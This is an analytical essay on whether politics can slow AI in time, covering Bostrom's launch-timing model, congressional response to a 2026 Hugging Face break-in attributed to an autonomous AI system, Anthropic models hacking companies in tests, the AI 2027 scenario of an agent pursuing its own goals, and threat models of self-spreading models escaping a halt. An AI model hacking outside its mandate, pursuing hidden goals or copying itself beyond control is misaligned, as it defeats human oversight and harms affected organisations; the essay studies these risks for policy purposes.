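Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety work reduces the risk. In the simplest version, the best moment to launch is when the probability of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the lower rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%, and a world that starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, and never to launch at 99%. His case for waiting therefore depends on people using the time for safety work.

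In the fuller version of the argument, safety progress is not steady. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what the final design will be. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a few months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. He expects progress to slow once the easiest problems are solved, first to about its earlier rate and then to a much lower one.

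*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario that assigns numbers to these phases. In it, AGI is five years away, and an immediate launch, if it were possible, would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. The first two columns below are Bostrom's assumptions, and the last is calculated from them.

| Period | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
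| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 38.7% |
| Just after AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 27.0% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 20.2% |
| The next five years | 5 years | 5% | 15.6% |
| After that | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The best pause after AGI in this scenario is 1.3 years. The first 0.3 years reduce the risk by about as many percentage points as the five years before AGI. Extending the pause from 1.3 to 2.3 years would lower the risk only from 20.2% to 19.2%. That isn't enough to justify the delay, because 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes in that year and Bostrom discounts future benefits by 3% a year.

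If people can also speed up the period before AGI, the best launch date comes 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have become available, because they would skip the five-year wait and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%, six percentage points higher, but everyone would get the benefits five years sooner.

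That advice weakens as the starting risk rises. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI would have arrived by default, even when people are free to launch sooner. The best date also depends on how far off AGI is, because more people die during a longer wait. If AGI is twenty years away and the other assumptions stay the same, the best launch date is still 12.8 years earlier than the default at an initial risk of 80%, and 9.3 years earlier at 99%.

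Bostrom also tests what happens if the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, for example because near-AGI systems make it easier to build biological weapons. Doubling the death rate leaves the best pause at 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, but shortens it from about nine months to less than four months if the initial risk is 20%. So extra danger during a pause is a reason to keep it short, but it doesn't remove the case for pausing.

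Another version lets developers run safety tests and use the results to decide when to launch. Testing extends the pause in this scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%, averaged over a wide range of possible starting risks. In some other scenarios it shortens the wait, because good results allow an earlier launch. These results support judging a slowdown partly by whether officials can adjust it.

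### Whose interests the model counts

Bostrom's analysis is "person-affecting", meaning that it considers only the interests of people alive now. If humanity dies out, the model counts the years those people lose but not the loss of all future generations. This makes a large gamble much easier to justify.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the model, which is based on years of healthy life, ignores most of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may prefer a world they can understand. Another commenter added that the answer depends largely on the choice of ethical framework, because a large gamble is bound to look reasonable if the only goal is to extend the lives of the present generation and only AI can do that. Others pointed out that some failures could be worse than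 death, such as a future in which a few powerful people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as one consideration that a wider moral outlook might include, not as a complete guide to the decision. He argues that governments already spend much more on their current citizens than on distant generations. His critics answered, correctly, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom showed in earlier work that very long delays can be justified if they reduce the risk of extinction and future generations count.

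The objection changes how long people should be willing to wait, but not which months are most useful. Someone who cares deeply about future generations could still accept Bostrom's claim that safety work goes fastest just after AGI arrives, because that claim comes from his assumptions about research. Its main weakness is that nobody has yet measured how quickly safety improves once researchers have a human-level system to study, so his percentages only illustrate a plausible pattern.

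### What an early delay is worth

These numbers give a rough estimate of the effect of an early, blunt backlash. Suppose it delays AGI by one year while safety research continues at its normal pace. In the scenario above, the risk when AGI arrives falls from 38.7% to 36.8%, about two percentage points. If the year of delay came immediately after AGI instead, the risk would fall from 38.7% to 22%, nearly 17 points. Doubling the pace of safety work before AGI narrows the gap, but the later delay would still reduce risk about four times as much.

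If a 1.3-year pause is going to happen after AGI anyway, delaying AGI by a year lowers the final risk by only one percentage point, from 20.2% to 19.2%. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, that gain does not make up for the 2.5% of people who would die while waiting, but someone who gives weight to future generations could reasonably accept the trade. The estimate assumes that safety research continues during the delay, so a moratorium that also deprived researchers of chips would achieve less.

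The effect on the later pause matters more. If an early backlash raised the chance of a 1.3-year pause after AGI from 50% to 60%, the expected risk would fall by about 1.8 points, slightly more than from a one-year delay before AGI. The backlash could raise that chance by leaving behind a law that officials can activate later, or a public that expects companies to stop and test their systems. It could also lower the chance, if an early pause seemed pointless and made people less willing to support another. Bostrom thinks that a moratorium that comes out of a general mobilization against AI is more likely to last too long than one designed by technical officials. An early backlash therefore lowers risk by a point or two through delay, but its influence on what governments and companies do after AGI arrives could raise or lower risk by several times as much.

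## Whether politics can respond as fast as a takeoff moves

An early backlash can influence what happens after AGI arrives only if governments can act fast enough. Four delays separate an event inside an AI company from a rule that changes the company's behaviour. The first is noticing, the time before people outside the company learn what happened. The second is mobilizing, the time they need to put real pressure on someone with power. Deciding then lasts until a government adopts a binding rule, and enforcing lasts until a company changes its behaviour because of that rule.

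People tend to overlook the last delay, between a law's enactment and the date it takes effect. New York enacted its RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced AI models, in December 2025, but companies don't have to comply until January 1, 2027. The delays can also overlap, or start before anything has gone wrong.

### How far AI moves between elections

Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. METR's "time horizon" is one way to see how much AI can change in that time. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

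Estimates of its growth differ. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in May that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's figure in June was about four months.

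| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 16-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3-fold | 11-fold | About one working month |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | About half a working year |
| 89 days | 17-fold | About 300-fold | More than two working years |

The table starts from 16 hours because METR's measurements become unreliable above that length. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could only put the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours". Nobody has measured whether the trend continued after that. A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into danger or faster research.

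The next federal election is never more than two years away. Someone who becomes alarmed at a random point in the cycle waits a year on average, and the new Congress meets about two months after the vote. Even so, at the middle rate, AI systems would be handling tasks eight times as long by election day, so voters would be choosing representatives to deal with more capable systems than the ones that had alarmed them.

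### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The public dates of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allow a check on these delays. On July 16, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21.

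The incident therefore came to light within days, partly because the victim was another company with its own reasons to publish. Disclosure took much longer when the developer knew more than anyone else. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. If a model misbehaves without harming an outsider, the public may never hear about it.

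Some politicians reacted almost at once. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 21, the same day as OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test advanced models before release. He had almost certainly been preparing it for some time. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. On July 28 more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published a letter that asked governments to preserve the option to "buy time" but did not ask for a pause.

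Formal pressure on OpenAI built more slowly. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members asked for the company's internal logs of the incident by August 24 and received some of them on August 31. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation with a letter dated September 9, fifty days after OpenAI's admission. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, set an October 1 deadline and accused the company of redacting important details. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the investigation a mild concession to public opposition. That seems fair in regulatory terms, since a Senate inquiry can embarrass a company and extract documents but can't require it to change how it tests its models.

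The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the inquiry is poor evidence of how quickly regulators respond to an incident.

Congress came closest to a decision in mid-September. On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". By September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in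 Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even be able to introduce a bill before the election.

That same day, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), its main measures were internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it left open the possibility of later regulation.

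The companies kept releasing models throughout these months.

| Month in 2026 | Response to the incident | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| July | Disclosures, first bills, employees' letter | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 |
| August | Partial release of logs to the House, outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research | Grok 4.6 |
| September | Senate investigation, failed talks on a bill, voluntary accord | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |

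OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, to selected customers on September 3, six days before Hawley sent his letter. The July incident mainly involved an unreleased research model, which OpenAI compared in scale to a version of GPT-5.6 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. By the time senators asked about the incident, the company was already selling a more advanced product line. Only the companies' own temporary pauses had slowed any training by then.

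On December 4, 141 days after the first disclosure, AP found that several regulatory bills were still circulating in Congress without a clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Washington did adopt one binding AI rule that autumn, but on a different subject. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted American chips through data centers abroad. Newspapers had reported 18 days earlier that the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The rule may already have been in preparation, but it shows that an agency with existing powers can act within weeks if the president's priorities allow it.

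The incident was a mild test in one respect, since it killed nobody and most people did not feel its effects. A worse accident would produce more pressure to act, but it would not automatically remove any of the obstacles that blocked a decision this time, which had little to do with how alarmed people were. Congress was about to go home to campaign, the parties disagreed about state laws, and the president opposed binding rules.

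### The political calendar

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be friendlier to regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a final vote, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to do so.

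National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. It argues that safety rules would have a better chance with support from both parties, or as part of a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorization.

Democrats disagree among themselves too, about licensing, liability, taxation and which committee should handle AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel in the House because it would take over some of their work. In a discouraging precedent, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards in 2024, and AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Congress did little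 to follow up.

Congress has moved faster on electricity than on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill introduced in September that would change federal permitting and protect households from the cost of powering data centers. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, a margin above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Senators agree much more readily about household electricity costs than about how companies should train their models, so the slowness of Congress is not the only obstacle to AI safety law.

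New York and Illinois have already passed safety laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, ten days before the Hugging Face disclosure, but its audit requirement doesn't start until 2028. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that such laws largely call for companies to write their own safety plans and follow them. These rules are modest, but states that have them at least have a statute they can amend.

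### Which forecast the calendar has to beat

Whether this calendar is too slow depends on when a takeoff starts, and the doubling times give a rough range for that. Suppose AI can run whole research projects once its time horizon reaches a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is seven doublings from the 16 hours of March 2026. AI would get there in late November 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in July 2028 if it takes four months, and in April 2030 if it takes seven.

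The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, estimated in April 2026 that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At the slower rate, the date moves to late October 2028, days before the next presidential election. The calculation extends a trend past the point where METR can measure it, so small differences between these dates mean very little. The date could plausibly fall before or after the election.

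Other forecasts vary even more widely. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a prediction, and the company has commercial reasons to sound ambitious. But Chan and colleagues, many of whom work outside the AI companies, reach a similar date by extrapolating METR's recent trend. If that trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take experts several months, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

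The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, their median date for it was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, lie between these extremes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites the site's median date for the first general AI system as mid-2030. By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032.

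Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A software-driven takeoff could begin much earlier, when AI could do AI research but still performed poorly in, say, law or teaching. The experts' 2050 date is therefore not a direct forecast of when a takeoff would start, though someone who expects AGI that late probably expects slower progress in research too.

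If OpenAI meets its target, the important months will come while Trump is still president, and the available rules will be existing state laws plus anything he signs or Congress passes over his veto. A backlash that builds towards the 2028 election would arrive too late to affect the first decisions. If AI reaches that level in 2030, a president elected in 2028 would have had more than a year in office, which is enough time to pass a law but perhaps not to write detailed regulations and hire inspectors. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast is right, at least ten federal elections would come first. Ordinary politics could cope with that pace, and the bigger worry would be that voters lose interest.

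Nobody can tell yet which of these forecasts is right, but preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. A government that prepares for 2028 and then finds it had until 2047 has spent some money and may have burdened companies with premature rules. If it plans for 2047 and the takeoff comes in 2028, it has no tools to respond. This is a reason to prepare early even if the early dates seem unlikely. It is a weaker reason to impose heavy restrictions now, because they would do much more harm if the later dates are right.

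### A leak and an angry public in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts a political response during a takeoff. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI agents to help build the next.

In the scenario AI 2027, opposition starts before the takeoff. In late 2026, as AI starts replacing some workers, 10,000 people protest in Washington. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, but the public can't use even a smaller version until July. In September the company builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals.

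In October a whistleblower gives a memo about those findings to *The New York Times*. Public anger is immediate, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The same month, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company executives to supervise OpenBrain. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers rebuild the system with safer methods, and people survive.

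The political response in the scenario is much faster than the real one in 2026. Mobilization takes days, and officials are inside the company within weeks. But the scenario also assumes that Agent-4 makes algorithms improve about fifty times as fast as people alone could, or roughly a year's progress every week. At that rate, a month between building Agent-4 and setting up the committee allows about four years of ordinary progress. The public learns of the danger only after AI has taken over most of the research, because until then the evidence is inside the company.

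The public's role is also limited. Anger gets the committee created, but ten insiders make the decision, and the two endings differ only in how a couple of them vote. The scenario is fiction and its numbers are guesses, so it can't show that a real committee would be so evenly divided. Still, it illustrates a plausible weakness in relying on backlash during a takeoff. The public can demand oversight quickly, but it can't judge technical questions about an AI system it has never seen, and it may be satisfied once a committee exists.

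The events of 2026 were more favourable to early action than those in *AI 2027*. The first widely reported case of AI agents acting together against their instructions involved systems that people could still contain and investigate. This warned the public well before the stage that the scenario places in September 2027, but the warning did not lead to a binding rule.

### Making decisions in compressed time

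MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the general problem by imagining the technological and political changes of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

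The danger is that AI would speed up research while people still needed time to read, argue and sleep. If everything sped up tenfold, including thinking and debate, history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology advanced at its normal rate but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

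Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation. At that speed, a two-year electoral cycle would contain twenty years of progress at today's pace, and the 75 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the voluntary accord would contain about two years.

People often argue that governments act faster in emergencies. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. It approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Either response would be fast enough at today's rate of AI progress. At ten times that rate, a law passed in 45 days would come after the equivalent of fifteen months of today's progress, which is late but might still be in time to help. But the president asked for both laws,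 and Congress would take longer if it had to override a veto.

The executive branch can act faster still, as it did in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the head of Amazon reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic refused a request to withdraw the model, arguing that the flaw was narrow. The administration then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic removed public access to both worldwide because it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones in real time. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American companies and agencies on June 26, and lifted the controls completely on June 30.

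In this case, officials took days or weeks to decide on the controls and enforce them, but the pressure came from a company executive, not the public. The standard for lifting the controls was also unclear. Officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around Anthropic's safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. The controls also cut off customers' access to the models, whereas a takeoff would depend on what a company does with its models internally. The episode shows that officials can act quickly without a new law, but it is much weaker evidence that an emergency decision would be well targeted.

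### Starting before the emergency

Campaigners can shorten the mobilizing delay by organizing before a takeoff begins. The people who fought data centers in 2026 already have groups, mailing lists and experience of winning votes. AP reports that Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, launched a campaign of at least $1 million in early December to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. Phil Aroneanu, the group's head, thinks a halt would give Congress time to write good laws.

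The nuclear freeze movement is a mixed precedent. The freeze proposal began circulating in 1980, and about a million people marched in New York in June 1982. The House passed a nonbinding resolution in 1983, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the first treaty eliminating a whole class of their missiles until 1987. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for the treaty. Seven years was fast enough for an arms race between governments that had already built their weapons, but an AI campaign that started in 2026 and took as long would not succeed until 2033.

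Campaigners who mobilize people early also need to demand the right policy. AP cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but campaigners have little experience turning that worry into votes for a rule on internal research at a few companies.

Governments can shorten the other delays by doing the slow work in advance. They would notice changes sooner if companies had to report them. Chan and colleagues want standardized reports on how much AI research AI systems do and how quickly the systems improve, because existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what to measure. They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as American regulators do with nuclear plants and large banks. An on-site inspector might have learned about Anthropic's April incidents months before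 the public did.

Congress has taken small steps toward responding faster. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review, though the request carries no penalty for refusing. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed an AI caucus that would act as a rapid-response group after an incident, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of advanced AI, to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

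A legislature can speed up decisions by settling the difficult political questions in advance and giving an agency power to act when certain conditions arise. An agency that already had the authority to stop a training run could use it in days. Choosing the conditions would be difficult, since a threshold set too low would interrupt harmless work, and companies could try to keep their systems just below any threshold they knew about. Because officials could abuse this power, the law would also need a way for courts or Congress to reverse a bad decision quickly. Governments could also prepare by running war games to rehearse an intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues propose.

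Chan and colleagues also recommend using AI in policymaking so that officials can work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue for building AI tools for negotiation and collective decision-making before an intelligence explosion starts, and for removing rules that would make it needlessly hard for governments to use them. Such tools could help with drafting and analysis, which take up much of an agency's time. They would help less with bargaining between parties, where delay usually comes from disagreement. Officials who depended on AI to understand AI would also need an independent way to check its advice.

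Enforcement requires people and expertise, which take the longest to build. Lau and colleagues report that in July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, lost a director who had been in the job for three months. Offices like this one would have to enforce a law passed in an emergency, and Congress cannot create experienced inspectors in 45 days.

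Until January 2029, all of these federal preparations need either Trump's agreement or a two-thirds majority, but state governments don't face that constraint. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships, and they think states may move faster than Congress. A state that passed a reporting law in the spring of 2027 could hire staff that year and begin inspections in early 2028, around the time OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

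## Whether the means to stop AI last until the public wants to use them

Laws and inspectors can stop AI only while it depends on things a government can reach. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in a few large data centers, so a government that wanted a halt would know where to send inspectors. That may change, and a halt could become impractical before the public turns decisively against AI and elects people who agree.

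*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could take away governments' option to stop AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so he has a reason to stress urgency. But most of the mechanisms he describes don't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

### Developments that make a halt harder to enforce

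Barnett has in mind a halt like the one in a draft treaty by his colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

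Governments can enforce a halt to AI only if they know where the chips are. Smuggled chips leave few records, states may stockpile chips because they expect a ban, and armies may refuse to open their chip sites to inspectors. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Even if those chips are a small share of the world's total, the number that are untracked limits how large a secret training run could be. Barnett wants governments to count existing stocks, enforce export controls and require that new chips work only if they confirm their location. He also wants small customers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips.

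New chips are easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Tracking would get harder if chipmaking equipment spread to many more countries, so Barnett recommends export controls on that equipment. A simpler way of making chips would have the same effect, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

Developers are also learning to train one model across many separate clusters of chips, each of which could be small enough to escape monitoring. Frontier companies and smaller groups both publish research on this. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled operator might disguise that traffic, though.

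Better algorithms are a harder problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about five months. With sixfold annual progress, the top of Genewein and colleagues' range, they would need about six weeks. A model of that size isn't alarming in itself, since anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took four or five times as much computation. But the computation needed for much more capable models would fall too.

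None of Barnett's recommendations would slow algorithmic progress before a halt begins. During the halt, the draft treaty would restrict the research itself. Those restrictions could fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if governments hid their own programs. But probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly, and few governments could recruit the best of them in secret.

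A new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips could make the limits obsolete. "Reasoning" models already pose a milder version of this problem, because they become more capable when their operators run them for longer, and a limit on training doesn't cover that extra computation. But if dangerous levels of ability required a lot of it, only large, monitored clusters could supply it.

### Developments that make a halt more expensive

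Inspectors need devices that can detect whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. If they couldn't trust those devices, they might insist on seeing everything that runs on a chip, or on switching the chips off. A shutdown would work, but everyone who uses AI would lose it. Barnett therefore wants governments to pay for monitoring technology that can withstand attack by a state, with cameras and on-site inspectors as a backup.

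The difficulty of stopping AI would rise most sharply if somebody trained a model that Barnett calls "catastrophically dangerous". He uses the term for systems that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a system, or be modified to do either. Eight of the other fourteen developments on his list could lead directly to such a model.

Running such a model may take only a few chips, so from then on a government would have to control AI use even on very small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't remove this problem, because rivals could not confirm that every copy was gone. Training normally leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights (the numbers in a trained model) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

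If someone published or stole the model's weights, anyone with a small cluster might be able to run it. A model that could copy itself to new servers and acquire its own computing power would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a report in which RAND, an American research organization, considers measures as extreme as trying to shut down the global internet.

He proposes giving governments earlier warning through whistleblower protections and through reporting and inspection rules like those Chan and colleagues recommend. He admits this may not be enough, because benchmarks miss important abilities and nobody knows in advance how capable a model will be or how many untracked chips are too many. Governments may discover only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return, so he advises them to act early.

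### Developments that remove the political will

AI companies already lobby against regulation, and they will probably gain more money and influence. They could also use their own systems to persuade the public. Barnett mentions a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers or classified research programs. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are an encouraging precedent, since both sides accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Leaders may also be unwilling to threaten violators with serious consequences, though Barnett thinks anyone worried enough to restrain their own country's AI would probably follow through. An agreement would be harder to reach if many more countries had frontier AI, or if the United States and China went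 to war. Barnett suggests that these two governments start by exchanging information, such as the locations of their large data centers.

Barnett rates how easily governments could undo each development.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches and longer running times; training a dangerous model; releasing it; releasing an AI that can spread by itself |
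| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked new chips; distributed training; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Possible | Defeated chip monitoring; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

These ratings are judgments, but they are plausible, and they affect how much a late backlash could achieve. Three of the five political obstacles are rated reversible, but only one of the ten technical obstacles is. An angry public can weaken the AI companies and replace leaders who refuse inspections, but it can't make researchers forget an algorithm or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

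### Whether reliance on AI makes stopping unpopular

Dependence on AI is the political obstacle most likely to grow while the public waits. Once firms, armies and households rely on it, the losses from stopping are obvious, while the harm that stopping would prevent remains uncertain. Investors who built data centers expecting continued progress would lose money. People who hope AI will find a cure for their illness would also object, even if no cure exists yet.

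*Want to Stop Building Data Centers?* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative American outlet Townhall, is an early political use of the argument. It quotes a pipefitter at a data center near Reno, who thinks opponents of construction should "start breaking out paper and pencils again". The writer claims, without a source, that a quarter of Americans use AI every day, and concludes that they need more data centers whatever they tell pollsters.

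That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can use a product and still want limits on how companies make it. Many drivers support emissions standards. A ban on training more capable models would leave today's assistants working. Dependence on AI is a much stronger reason to keep it running than to keep improving it, which is partly why Barnett wants a halt that spares existing systems. But if a dangerous model already exists, the halt has to restrict ordinary use too, and dependence becomes a far more serious obstacle.

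Armies are an exception because they need AI to give them an advantage over an opponent. A general can accept a freeze at today's level only if the other side freezes too.

A country can sometimes stop using a technology it depends on heavily. Nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident in 2011, but by May 2012 every Japanese reactor was offline. Japan could replace the lost power with imported gas, at considerable expense. But a hospital that had dismissed the people who used to do an AI system's work could not replace the system quickly.

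### Whether governments would still have to listen

The leverage argument concerns how much the public's wishes count, rather than how dependence changes them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments heed their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

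AI could weaken each of these reasons. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could fund themselves from company profits. Automated police would not refuse an unjust order, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to propose, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. If the backlash came late, its supporters could then win an election without gaining much control over AI.

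Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and so have less reason to invest in their people. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate share rose towards levels like those, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had taken hold.

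Not all rentier states have treated their people badly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, became one of the world's richest and happiest countries. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

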